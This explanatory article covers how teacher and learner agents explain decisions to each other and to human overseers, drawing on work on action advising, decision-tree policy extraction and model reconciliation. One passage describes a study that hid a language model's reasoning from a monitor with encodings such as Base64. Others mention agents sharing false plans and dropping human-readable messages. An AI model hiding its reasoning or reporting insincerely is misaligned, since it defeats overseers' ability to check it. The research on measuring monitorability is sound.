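# Teacher and learner agents: explaining their decisions to each other and to people

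## Teachers, learners and human overseers

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. It may steer a robot, play a game or write text. Many agents learn by trial and error, which is slow, so researchers have long tried to speed this up by having an agent that already performs well, the teacher, help one that does not, the learner. A system in which some agents teach and others learn is called a pedagogical multi-agent system. Patil (2022) argued in *Explainability in autonomous pedagogically structured scenarios* that such agents need to explain their decisions to one another, and that research had concentrated on explaining agents to humans instead. Explanations for humans are still needed, because somebody has to judge, predict or correct what the agents do. This person, the overseer, may need a quite different explanation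 from the one that helps a learner.

### A rescue team

In *Explainable Action Advising for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Campbell and colleagues (2022) used a simulated rescue mission in which two robots, an engineer and a medic, move through a grid of rooms. The medic can heal a victim only after the engineer has cleared the rubble in the way. The smaller layout has four rooms and one victim, the larger has fourteen rooms and two victims, and every room contains rubble. Both robots begin as novices, and an experienced teacher advises each of them.

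The state is the condition of the world at a given moment, which here means where the robots and victims are and which rooms contain rubble. An action leads to a new state and sometimes to a reward, a number that represents success. The team receives 10 points for each victim healed and nothing for clearing rubble, so the engineer's work leads to a reward only later, when the medic heals a victim. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. A policy can be a table or a handwritten set of instructions. Often it is a neural network, in which case the rule is spread across a large set of numbers and no person can read it directly.

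Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that improve a policy by means of rewards. In the standard account, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, the agent seeks the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Many versions also discount later rewards:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here π is the policy, rₜ is the reward at step t, E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a victim healed ten steps from now adds about 3.5 points instead of 10. The formula measures only reward, so training produces a policy that scores well, but an explanation of any single move has to come from somewhere else.

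No agent in the rescue mission sees everything, a condition called partial observability. In the twenty-room version used by Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, the robots know only about the rubble and victims they have already discovered, and rubble may hide a victim. Partial observability often forces an agent to rely on past observations as well as the current one, and it can also hide other agents' intentions, as *Game Theory and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. The medic may see exactly where the engineer is without knowing where it will go next.

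That gap is the reason for theory of mind, a term from psychology for an agent's model of what another agent knows, believes and wants. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes how two people who work together form rough models of each other's goals and abilities and use them to coordinate. A robot's model can be quite simple, such as a set of probabilities for where the engineer will go next. A teacher benefits from an estimate of what the medic has already learned. The overseer also expects the robots to behave in certain ways, and usually wants an explanation when one doesn't.

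### Ways of teaching

Teachers mostly work through external input that the learner can take in, rather than by copying their knowledge directly into the learner. According to *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance* (2021), direct copying often fails because the teacher's knowledge is inaccessible or does not fit the learner's internal format. An engineer and a medic, for example, do not even have the same set of actions.

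In the simplest case, the teacher suggests an action, such as telling the engineer to go east now. Researchers call this action advising. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017) observes that very different agents, including people, can all use a suggested action, however they work internally. The teacher can instead choose a few informative examples, perhaps one room where clearing rubble first is right and one where it wastes time, and the learner has to find the rule that separates them.

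In a demonstration, the teacher performs the task and the learner imitates the teacher. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the teacher–learner framework to Torrey and Taylor, whose teacher gave action advice on demand, and notes that others later adapted it to imitation. Demonstrations can take little time to give. *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance* describes a case in which three minutes of human play substantially cut the time an agent needed to reach a given score. A written explanation adds the reason for an action, which the learner can in principle apply to new situations if it can process language.

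Lastly, the teacher's outputs can serve as training data. In distillation, researchers record what the teacher does in many situations and train a second model to reproduce it. They do this either to make a new learner that acts on its own, or to make a simpler copy that people can read, in which case the original keeps acting.

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) tried to make readable copies of trained neural networks. They let the networks play video games and a control task for 1,000 episodes each, reduced every game screen to sixteen numbers, and recorded the network's action. They then fitted simple models to these records, including decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no tests that end in an action. The trees generally did better than the two kinds of regression they tried. But even a short tree may be hard to understand if readers can't tell what the sixteen machine-made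 numbers mean.

The two purposes also require different data. A copy that errs once can end up in a situation the original never met, and recordings of the original alone don't show what to do there. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by using DAgger, a procedure that lets the copy act too and adds the original's choices in the situations the copy reaches to the training data. Covering these situations matters a great deal for a learner that must act alone, and probably less for a copy used only to explain the original.

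### Three exchanges

An explanation is information about why an agent made a decision, given to a particular recipient. The definition includes the recipient because the same decision may need to be explained differently to different recipients. Sreedharan et al. give the example of a doctor who explains a diagnosis one way to the patient and another way to colleagues. The rescue team has three such exchanges, each with its own standard of success.

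The teacher gives the learner explanations to improve the learner's policy. "Go east, because that room contains rubble" is a good explanation if the engineer later clears rubble sooner, including in rooms the advice didn't cover.

The learner's explanations help the teacher teach better. The engineer might report that it intends to go west because it has no record of the eastern room, and the teacher can then correct the record instead of repeating the instruction. Some methods already depend on a limited form of this exchange. Fachantidis and colleagues note that most of the successful methods for rationing advice require the learner to announce its intended action. They thought this unrealistic in many settings, since nobody can expect a human game player to announce each move, and designed a method that can work without it.

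When either agent explains a decision to an overseer, the overseer wants to know what the robots will do and whether to step in. The explanation doesn't need to improve anyone's policy. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing a system before deployment, monitoring it during use and investigating incidents afterwards. Someone monitoring a live mission has only seconds to consider a decision, whereas an investigator can spend a week on one.

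The same explanation can suit one recipient and fail another. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, the teacher explained its advice by sending a path through a decision tree. The path contained the tests that applied, whether each came out true or false, and the resulting action. The learner needed no prose; it added the path to its own tree and could reuse it wherever the same tests gave the same results. The researchers left the question of whether people could follow such paths to future work.

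Zhang and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, tested this with 29 university students. The participants watched a robot, predicted its next move, read an explanation and predicted again. One version put the tree path into fixed template sentences, and another used a language model to turn the path into ordinary prose. People predicted significantly better with the prose than with the template, and about as well as with explanations by a human expert. So a form that a learner can store directly served people worse than a rewording of the same path. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different policies and no artificial learner received the prose. Conversely, the sentence "The engineer is exploring before it clears anything" would help an overseer a good deal, but a learner whose network accepts only room coordinates could not use it.

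Machines and people also differ in how much detail they can handle. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that a proof with gigabits of supporting detail may suit a machine that has to verify a decision, but it would overwhelm a person.

Systems in which several agents tutor human pupils are a separate subject, although they share some vocabulary with this one. *From Untamed Black Box to Interpretable Pedagogical Orchestration* (Kadir, 2026) describes ES-LLMs, a mathematics tutor whose agents teach children rather than one another. Explicit rules choose each teaching move, using a running estimate of what the pupil has mastered, and a language model only puts the move into words. One rule forbids a hint before the pupil has attempted the problem; when it applies, the screen shows that the hint was denied and why. An auditor can therefore look up the rule behind a move, though the language model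 may not always follow its instruction to leave the move unchanged. Six human experts preferred this tutor to a single language model in 91.7% of 144 comparisons. The learning results come only from simulated pupils. In those simulations, the single model produced a larger gain in estimated mastery than ES-LLMs (0.70 against 0.40) but gave far more hints per dialogue (6.8 against 0.44). Kadir argues that too much help inflated the single model's gain, which is plausible but would need to be tested with real pupils.

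### Legibility and fidelity

Legibility is how easily a given reader can follow an output and check whether it is correct. Fidelity is how closely an explanation or a simplified model matches what the agent does. An explanation can have one without the other.

A complete printout of the medic's neural network would accurately record everything that made the medic turn left, but no overseer could follow it. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) deliberately made a language model's reasoning similarly hard to read. They disguised the text that the model writes before its answer, for example with Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. An automated grader's legibility scores fell to between zero and half of the maximum, depending on the disguise. They scored separately whether all the necessary steps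 were present, and an unreadable text could still earn full marks for this if an expert could decode it. They did not try to measure whether the text reflects the model's inner computation, on the ground that nobody can yet interpret that computation well enough to compare the two.

Emmons and colleagues use "legibility" more narrowly, for whether a person can follow the reasoning, right or wrong. The broader definition also includes whether the reader can check that the output is correct. The reader can also be a language model. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg and Sridhar (2026) tested whether weaker models could finish a task from part of a stronger model's reasoning. The reasoning of the best performers ranked lowest on this test. Roboticists use "legibility" for a different idea, movement that makes a robot's goal obvious to an onlooker.

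An explanation can be clear but false. The engineer's move east, for example, fits both a rescue-first policy, which clears rubble as soon as the engineer finds any, and one that explores every room first. Zhang and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to explain such ambiguous moves by an engineer or medic that was in fact exploring. With only sample states and actions, GPT-4 tended to assume the rescue-first policy and identified the true strategy in none of 20 cases, but with the path from the decision tree it succeeded in 18. The sample is small, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

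A reader's satisfaction with an explanation is weak evidence that it accurately describes the agent's strategy. The participants could not reliably detect false statements in the explanations. They predicted better with explanations based on the tree path than with those based on sample states, but showed no significant preference for them. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation did not match the robot's strategy and said they had accepted it anyway because it could have been right for some other robot.

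Researchers have more direct measures. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) defines the fidelity of a simplified policy as the percentage of states in which it chooses the same action as the original. Fidelity is easy to compute, but a high score doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. One of the networks that Qian and colleagues trained on Ms. Pac-Man took the same action throughout its recorded play, so a copy with a single instruction would match that play perfectly and explain almost nothing. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a test that hides from the agent whatever the explanation marks as critical and measures how far its performance drops. If the engineer supposedly went east because of rubble there, but does just as well without any information about rubble, the explanation was wrong.

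How faithful an explanation must be to serve an overseer is open to dispute. Zhang and colleagues concede that their explanations may not represent the real decision process, but argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough for its purpose, much as people predict a pet's behaviour without an accurate theory of its mind. That seems right for someone who has to keep out of a robot's way, but it is less convincing for an audit. In a further test, the robots followed a fixed patrol route and ignored victims and rubble. Working from sample states, GPT-4 predicted the next move correctly in well over half of the cases but never identified the reason for it. An overseer with the same information could have predicted fairly well where the medic would go, but would not have known that it would walk past the victims.

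## A proposal for what learner agents should explain

Patil, who complained that researchers neglected explanation between agents, draws on the theory of education to propose what such explanations should cover. In teacher-centred pedagogy the teacher presents the material, while in learner-centred pedagogy the learners explore it for themselves. Patil prefers a newer mixture of the two called learning-centred pedagogy, in which the teacher adapts its methods to the time, resources and money available. A teacher in the rescue mission might give the engineer exact directions when time is short and let it explore otherwise.

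Omicini (2020) made the case before Patil, arguing in *Not just for humans* that agents should explain themselves to other agents first and to people second. One example is a legal system in which some agents are neural networks trained on legal databases and others apply formal logic to written law. Existing message standards let these agents exchange statements, but Omicini thinks each agent has to understand how the others reached their conclusions before they can put a well-reasoned joint proposal to a human decision-maker. The need is greatest in open systems, where agents join and leave, nobody can inspect their workings or assume that they are sincere, and reputation is a poor guide.

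The weak point is that an insincere agent can also give an insincere explanation. Omicini's definition doesn't help with this. It treats explanation as something the explainer does alone, by converting knowledge from one form of representation to another, such as an equation into a graph. The result counts as an explanation whether or not anyone understands it. Omicini suggests measuring an agent's explanatory power by how many of these forms it can handle and switch between. The forms would be easy to count, but an engineer could receive the same bad advice in five of them and still learn nothing from it.

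### Three requirements

Patil lists three attributes that an explainable teaching system must have. Its learners must be able to consider what would have happened had they acted differently (counterfactual thinking) and discuss the result with the teacher. For example, an engineer that wasted ten steps on an empty room might work out that the medic would have reached the victim sooner if the engineer had gone east. The engineer needs a way to estimate the outcome of a move it never made, such as a simulation of the mission, but Patil does not specify one.

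The system must also let agents join and leave at any time without human help. A replacement medic that arrives halfway through would need to know which rooms the team has searched and why the engineer is digging where it is. Patil relies on explanations to provide this information. Explanations are probably hardest to write for a newcomer, because no other agent yet knows what it believes.

Finally, a teacher with complete knowledge of the system must be able to break a complicated task into simple subtasks that it can explain, within limits on time, resources and cost. "Heal the victim in the far room" might become "clear the eastern doorway", then "send the medic through". Many teachers don't have complete knowledge. Patil's own abstract describes teachers and learners who are both sometimes unaware of parts of their environment.

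### Four kinds of explanation

The proposal centers on four kinds of explanation. Patil gives no sample messages, so the examples here are invented for the rescue team.

| Kind | What it should convey | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Why an agent behaved as it did, drawing on its own past experience or that of agents with similar tasks | "I cleared the north room first because rubble there held up the medic on earlier missions." |
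| Intention | Why a course of action serves the agent's own objective and the team's | "I am going east to open a path, so that the medic can reach the victim." |
| Timely | Which instructions come first and which can wait, for a teacher that cannot watch every agent | "I am clearing the east room now and will search the west room afterwards." |
| Perceptual | Why an agent adopted or discarded what other agents told it | "The medic reported an open corridor, but I have since seen rubble there, so I ignored the report." |

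These four kinds overlap. "Timely" describes when an explanation arrives, while the other three labels describe what it is about, so an explanation of any of those three kinds can be timely or late. Patil wants timely explanations to set out priorities and intention explanations to show how agents prioritise their tasks, so the engineer's message about the east and west rooms would fit either row. Behavioural and intention explanations also overlap, because Patil's behavioural kind includes the reasons for pursuing one objective over another. It would be simpler to require every explanation to be timely and to sort them only by content.

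Perceptual explanations are the most distinctive kind and perhaps the most useful. If the medic walks into a blocked corridor because the engineer reported it open, both the teacher and a human overseer would want to know where the mistaken belief came from, which they could not learn from a list of the medic's goals.

The list mostly covers what learners should explain to their teacher. In Patil's general description of the system, instructions and explanations pass in both directions, but none of the four kinds listed specifically requires a teacher to give reasons for its advice.

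### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Patil builds the four kinds on the belief-desire-intention model, a long-established way of designing agents. Beliefs are the agent's current information about the world, which may be wrong and which it revises as it explores. Desires are what it wants to achieve. Intentions are the plans it has committed its limited resources to. The engineer might believe that rubble blocks the eastern room, desire that the medic reach the victim, and intend to go east and clear the way.

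This design suits explanation because the agent stores its reasons separately from its actions, so a program can look them up and put them into a sentence. A neural-network policy usually doesn't store reasons this way, so someone would have to infer the beliefs and intentions from the engineer's behaviour, and the inference could be wrong.

### Correcting another agent's model

Patil also draws on model reconciliation, which treats an explanation as a correction to somebody else's model of the task. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. A person who doesn't know this will think the tucking is a wasted step, so the explanation tells them that moving requires a tucked arm.

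In their notation, π* is the robot's plan, Mᴿ is the robot's model of the task and Mᴴ is the person's. C(π*, M) is the cost of the plan according to model M, and C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan that M allows. The robot's plan is the best one by its own model but looks too expensive to the person:

C(π*, Mᴿ) = C*(Mᴿ), but C(π*, Mᴴ) > C*(Mᴴ)

A complete explanation is a set of corrections that turns Mᴴ into a model M′ in which the plan is optimal, so that C(π*, M′) = C*(M′). Every correction has to agree with the robot's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that the robot could otherwise choose convenient falsehoods.

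The shortest complete explanation can leave out a lot. If collapsed walls have changed the teacher's map in ten places, the engineer may only need to report the one blocked corridor that makes its detour worthwhile. But a short explanation can become inadequate when the person learns more. If they learn that Fetch must also crouch before moving, but don't know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso, the plan will seem to lack a step. A longer explanation can prevent this by including every fact the plan depends on.

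Finding the right corrections takes a lot of computation. Ten differences between two models can be combined in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and the program may have to compute the best plan for many of them. On one block-stacking problem, the search for the shortest complete explanation took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten.

The same group then tested the idea on people in a second paper, also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018). In the study, 22 people played a search-and-rescue robot and explained its route to a teammate whose map showed rubble in the wrong places. Participants who only had to convince the teammate mostly corrected every difference between the two maps, while those who also had to be brief mostly gave the shortest complete explanation, as the algorithm would.

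In a second experiment, 27 people judged whether a robot's route was the best available. They could buy an explanation for 5 points and earned 50 for a correct answer. Most people who bought an explanation answered correctly, but the accuracy figures cover only the cases where people bought one, so the experiment doesn't show how much the explanations improved their judgement. About a third of the time, people asked for an explanation even when the route was already the best one on their own map. The theory assumes that a person with the right model can find the best plan as well as the robot can, but evidently many people couldn't, or didn't want to risk points on their own judgement.

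The theory also assumes that the robot knows the person's model. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this unrealistic, since describing everything they believe would be cumbersome for users. It instead uses a language model to predict, from a user's question, how the person's model differs from the robot's. The assumption is easier to satisfy between agents, because an engineer can send its map to the teacher if both store maps in the same format. Two separately trained neural networks would have no such list of facts to compare.

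### Beliefs about beliefs

When agents can't read each other's models, they have to estimate them. Patil cites the interactive POMDP as the formal tool for this. In an ordinary POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), the agent can't observe the state directly, so it assigns a probability to each possible state, updates the probabilities after every observation and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Other agents appear only as noise that sometimes changes the world. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first published in 2005) adds models of the other agents to the state. If S is the set of physical states and M is the set of possible models of one other agent, the agent now needs beliefs about every combination in S × M.

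Those models can also contain beliefs, so beliefs can be nested. At level 0, the engineer has beliefs only about the rooms. At level 1, the teacher has beliefs about the rooms and about what the engineer believes. At level 2, the engineer has beliefs about what the teacher thinks the engineer believes. The nesting can in principle go on forever, so a designer has to stop it at some level.

Suppose that each of four rooms either contains rubble or doesn't, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible maps. Even if the engineer is always certain of its map, rightly or wrongly, the teacher must work out what each of 16 possible engineers would do. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that with M models at each level and l levels, the number of planning problems grows roughly as Mˡ. With 16 models, that is 256 problems at two levels and 4,096 at three. Fourteen rooms have 16,384 possible maps, which means about 268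 million problems at two levels and 4.4 trillion at three.

The count is too low, because a real engineer might be 70% sure about one room and 40% sure about another, and there are infinitely many such combinations. Each planning problem is also hard to solve. No known method solves such problems quickly in general if the mission has a fixed length, and no algorithm can solve all of them if it can run forever.

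Patil acknowledges the difficulty and leaves it open. The difficulty suggests a better argument for explanation between agents than those in the proposal. If the engineer reports which map it is using, the teacher can reduce its 16 possible engineers to one and plan accordingly. This only works if the report is true, and Patil warns that agents may share false plans because of malice, faults or conflicts. As a remedy, Patil mentions a method that computes a trust level for each agent from its past behaviour. This method would presumably catch an engineer that often sends wrong maps sooner than one that does so once, at a critical moment.

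### Trust in a faulty robot

Patil supports the claim that explanations affect trust by citing an experiment that Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) describe in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*. They recruited 220 people online and analysed the results of 202. Each person carried out three simulated missions with a scout robot, searching eight buildings per mission. The robot inspected each building and declared it safe or dangerous, and the person then decided whether to put on protective gear. Putting on the gear took time, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal and forced the team to start again.

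Half of the robots were always right. The others had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so they occasionally declared a dangerous building safe. Each robot gave one of four levels of explanation: none, the readings of two sensors, the readings of three sensors, or its confidence in the decision (for example, 78%). The program generated these by filling sentence templates with values from the robot's POMDP.

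For the robot that was always right, explanations made no significant difference. For the faulty robot, the averages were as follows.

| Explanation | Trust in the robot's ability (1–7) | Self-rated understanding (1–7) | Correct decisions | Successful missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.31 | 3.66 | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Two sensors | 4.28 | 4.46 | 74.0% | 43.0% |
| Three sensors | 6.07 | 5.71 | 87.0% | 93.7% |
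| Confidence | 6.15 | 5.51 | 91.9% | 97.0% |

The two-sensor version covered the chemical detector and the broken camera. People could learn from it that the camera was unreliable, but when the camera showed no gunmen, they still didn't know whether there were any. The third sensor was a microphone, which could pick up a suspicious conversation that contradicted the camera. Explanations therefore helped when people could tell from them what to do about a doubtful recommendation.

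The comparison has two weaknesses. Wang and colleagues added the three-sensor and confidence versions after seeing disappointing results from the two-sensor version, and at the same time removed an explicit reminder about protective gear. Also, all 18 people they excluded for incomplete data had received explanations. The difference in mission success is probably too large for either weakness to explain.

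The confidence figures helped people act but contained no information about the camera, so nobody could have used them to repair the robot. Even so, these participants rated their own understanding at 5.51, far above the group without explanations. Wang and colleagues found this concerning and admit that they never tested what people understood. A percentage may be enough for an overseer deciding whether to enter a building, but an engineer looking for the fault needs the sensor readings.

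### Gaps in the proposal

Patil's proposal contains no algorithm, experiment or metric. Patil calls for a standard metric for explanations in teaching systems, but one may not be enough, because teachers and overseers judge explanations by different standards. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that these standards can differ even when all the recipients are people, since the confidence figures supported decisions but were useless for diagnosis.

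The evidence for the claim is also indirect. Wang and colleagues studied explanations from a robot to a person, and model reconciliation began as a method for explaining plans to people. Both may apply to learner agents, but Patil doesn't test this or say what would have to change.

Overseers hardly appear in the proposal. Part of Patil's argument is that agents need to explain themselves to one another because they increasingly act without human intervention. But the main examples come from defence, including surveillance and attack, where somebody will surely want to check the agents' decisions. Patil does ask for messages in a "human-style format", which might let an overseer follow the exchange. However, Patil gives no reason for agents to need that format, and agents that communicate more efficiently in another format would have an incentive to drop it.

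The paper clearly states a neglected problem and gives designers a rough checklist. Anyone building a rescue team, for example, could usefully ask whether the engineer agent can explain why it rejected the medic's report.

### Contrastive explanations put to people

A later study comes closer to testing one item on the checklist. Patil's behavioural explanations include contrastive ones, which answer questions such as "why did you do this instead of that?" *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes a program that generates such answers for belief-desire-intention agents. The agent's possible plans form a tree, where some branches require several steps and others offer a choice. To explain an action, the program collects the goals above it in the tree, the conditions that made it possible or ruled out alternatives, and the agent's preferences among the remaining options.

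One of Winikoff's agents fetches its own staff card so it can get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague named Ann is not in her office and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. To explain why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the program keeps only the two parts relevant to that choice: the agent has its own card, and it prefers to use it. In tests on 1,000 random trees, the typical length of these contrastive explanations barely changed once full explanations grew beyond ten parts.

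Winikoff then surveyed people about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, and analysed 104 responses. One group read full explanations, another read contrastive ones, and a third read none. Contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than full ones for both machines. On a five-point scale, median trust with contrastive explanations was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone, compared with 3.0 to 3.17 with full explanations. But the medians with no explanation were 3.33 and 3.5, and neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than that. In two of the six scenarios, people who read full explanations were significantly less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who read no explanation.

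Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off. Two of the drone's three full explanations mentioned guiding a rescuer, although it was delivering supplies. This apparent mistake could also have reduced people's trust in the drone somewhat.

Winikoff's result is less surprising given the earlier experiment, in which Wang and colleagues also found no benefit from explanations when the robot was always right. Winikoff's machines likewise always behaved sensibly. An overseer needs explanations most when an agent is wrong, so neither result shows that overseers can do without them. Winikoff measured trust and opinions, not whether people could predict the machines' behavior or catch their errors.

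People preferred the shorter, contrastive explanations in two scenarios and the full ones in two others, with no significant preference in the rest. In one scenario, the drone flew towards a charging station. The full explanation included its low battery. The contrastive one gave only the reason it had moved instead of charging, which was that it was not yet at the station. This is true, but few people would have asked about it. Winikoff therefore recommends letting users name the alternative they have in mind. A teacher agent could often do this easily. If it advised the engineer to go east and the engineer went west, the alternative to explain is east.

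## Advice that comes with its reasons

Patil's list doesn't require a teacher to give reasons, and the teachers in early experiments on action advising gave none. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) studied a teacher that watches a learner practise a game and can only suggest the learner's next action, so the two agents need nothing in common except a set of actions.

### When to give advice

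The teacher can give only a fixed number of suggestions, called its advice budget. Advice is limited because human learners have limited patience, some systems restrict communication, and too much advice can hold back a learner that differs a lot from its teacher. The teacher therefore needs a rule for when to give advice.

The simplest rule, early advising, is to advise at every step until the budget runs out. Taylor, Carboni and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games*, added advice at fixed intervals, which spreads the same budget over more of the game. Both rules ignore what is happening at the time. A third rule, importance advising, saves the budget for states in which the choice of action matters, such as when a ghost is right next to Pac-Man. The teacher judges this from its action values. Q(s, a) is its estimate of the total reward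 from taking action a in state s and following its own policy afterwards. The importance of a state is the gap between the best and the worst action:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The teacher gives advice only if this gap reaches a chosen threshold. The fourth rule, mistake correcting, also requires the learner to announce its intended action, and the teacher gives advice only if that action is wrong. Since many learners can't announce their actions, Torrey and Taylor tried a variant called predictive advising, in which the teacher guesses the intended action from the learner's past behaviour.

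In Pac-Man, each teacher could give only 1,000 suggestions, about half the number of moves in one good game, while the learner trained for 1,000 games. Some of the teachers still sped up learning significantly. Mistake correcting generally worked best. Predictive advising came close when the teacher guessed well, and its guesses were right about 80% of the time or more when both agents perceived the game in the same way. A teacher with a cruder view of the game could even help a learner with a better one, and the learner then outperformed the teacher.

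The evidence for importance advising is weaker. It did only slightly better than early advising, and Torrey and Taylor reported the best of ten thresholds for each pair of agents. With a threshold of zero, importance advising is identical to early advising, so choosing the threshold after seeing the results was unlikely to make it look worse than early advising.

The gap is also a crude measure. Suppose the medic has four moves. In one state, three of them are worth 10 and one is worth −5; in another, one is worth 10 and three are worth −5. A novice needs advice much more in the second state, but the gap is 15 in both. Taylor and colleagues proposed two alternatives, based on the variance and the average deviation of the action values, but each of these also gives the same result for both states.

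The main weakness of bare advice, even when it is well timed, is that it applies only to the state in which the teacher gave it. An engineer that remembers being told to go east can reuse that advice only when the robots, rubble and victims are all in the same places again. Liang and Cruz (2026), in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, counted how often a learner that stored advice for exact states reused it in four control tasks. The learner reused advice 18 times on average while learning to balance a pole, once in a similar task with finer control, and never in two tasks with a four-legged robot.

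Advice without reasons can also mislead. Fachantidis and colleagues point out that the teacher's action values assume the learner will keep following the teacher's policy. A long detour may be the engineer's best move if it completes the detour, but it wastes time if the engineer returns to its own habits two steps later. From "go east" alone, the learner cannot tell that the advice depends on what the learner does next.

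### Turning a network into a tree

In Explainable Action Advising, a method Guo and colleagues developed for the rescue team and two other tasks, the teacher gives a reason with its suggestion. To obtain the reasons, they first converted the teacher's neural network into a decision tree using VIPER, an algorithm from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018).

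VIPER extends DAgger, the procedure that Zhang and colleagues used to copy their robots' policies. In the first round the network plays, and the program records the network's action in each state and fits a tree to these records. In every later round the latest tree plays. The program adds to the records what the network would have done in each state the tree reached, then fits a new tree. At the end it keeps the tree that performed best.

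DAgger treats all mistakes alike, whereas VIPER gives each state a weight:

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the value of the state if the network continues with its policy. Suppose the network's choice is worth 10 in each of two states. In the first, the only alternative is worth 9, so the weight is 1, because a mistake would do little harm. In the second, the alternative is worth −5, so the weight is 15. The program draws its training examples in proportion to these weights, so the second state appears 15 times as often as the first, and the tree uses its limited branches for the decisions that matter most.

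If the network always picks the action with the highest value, V(s) equals max Q(s, a), and the weight is the same as the importance I(s). The states in which a teacher using importance advising steps in are therefore the ones VIPER weights most heavily.

Bastani and colleagues trained decision trees with fewer than 1,000 nodes that played the video game Pong perfectly, although the trees received the positions of objects instead of the raw screen. Trees trained with DAgger were about ten times as large. The researchers wanted to verify how the player would behave, and a program can check a tree far more easily than a neural network. In a simplified version of Pong, the checking program found a situation in which the tree would lose, and lengthening the paddle slightly solved the problem.

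A decision tree that a program can check may still be too big for a person to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says of VIPER that one can always list the rules behind a given action, but that people can't work through a deep tree. A balanced tree with 1,000 nodes has about 500 leaves, each roughly nine tests from the top, so an overseer can follow the tests behind one action but can't keep all 500 paths in mind. VIPER's trees may also be larger than necessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that they don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

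*MAVIPER* (2022) explains that VIPER also assumes a network trained as a single agent. The engineer and medic have to work together, and Guo and colleagues made a separate tree for each robot. The trees earned the same average reward as the original networks, so converting the networks to trees apparently lost little performance in these tasks.

### Passing on the path

During training, one of three things happens at each step.

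1. If advice that the learner has already stored covers the current state, the learner may follow it without using any of the budget.
2. Otherwise the teacher may give advice, depending on the remaining budget and on one of the four timing rules. It sends the action together with the path through its tree that led there. The learner stores the path and takes the action.
3. If neither applies, the learner acts on its own neural policy.

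Reinforcement learning then updates the neural policy from everything that happened, including the advised moves.

A path for the engineer might be "if there is rubble in the eastern room and no engineer there, go east". The learner finds the part of the path that is already in its own tree and adds only the missing tests, gradually rebuilding the parts of the teacher's tree that it has needed. If the teacher is too unsure of an action, it can send the action without the path, so that the learner doesn't memorise a doubtful rule.

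A path is useful largely because it tests only some of a state's features. If a state consists of 20 yes-or-no features and the path tests three of them, the other 17 can have any values, so one piece of advice covers up to 2¹⁷ = 131,072 states instead of one.

The learner relies on its stored advice less as training goes on, which gives it a chance to become better than its teacher. In training round j it should follow the advice with probability γʲ, where γ is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.999, the learner follows applicable advice 37% of the time after 1,000 rounds and less than 1% of the time after 5,000. (The published pseudocode has the comparison the wrong way round, which would make the learner rely on advice more and more, but the text is clear about the intention.)

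### Refusing advice

Guo and colleagues also used the paths to help a learner recognise bad advice. They trained a teacher in a four-room mission without rubble and had it advise robots in a mission with rubble. The teacher might tell the medic to go straight to a victim and give the path "victim in the next room: yes; so enter" as its reason. The medic sees that rubble blocks the room. Because the path includes no check for rubble, the medic rejects the advice and follows its own policy.

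Under the formal rule, the learner rejects advice if the path tests a feature that doesn't exist in its own environment, or if its current state contains a feature that didn't exist in the teacher's environment. The second condition covers the medic's case and doesn't use the path. A learner given only the advice and a list of the features its teacher had trained with could apply this condition just as well, but the experiments include no such learner.

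The rule needs this list because the learner can't tell from a path alone why it leaves out rubble. If teacher and learner share an environment, the omission means that rubble made no difference to the decision, and the learner can safely reuse the advice whether or not there is any. But if the teacher has never encountered rubble, the omission means only that the teacher didn't know about it. The rule also wastes some good advice, because the medic will reject a sensible suggestion to leave a dead end if there is rubble nearby.

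### The tests

Guo and colleagues tried the method in three kinds of task, each time with all four timing rules.

| Task | Advice budget | Training episodes | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
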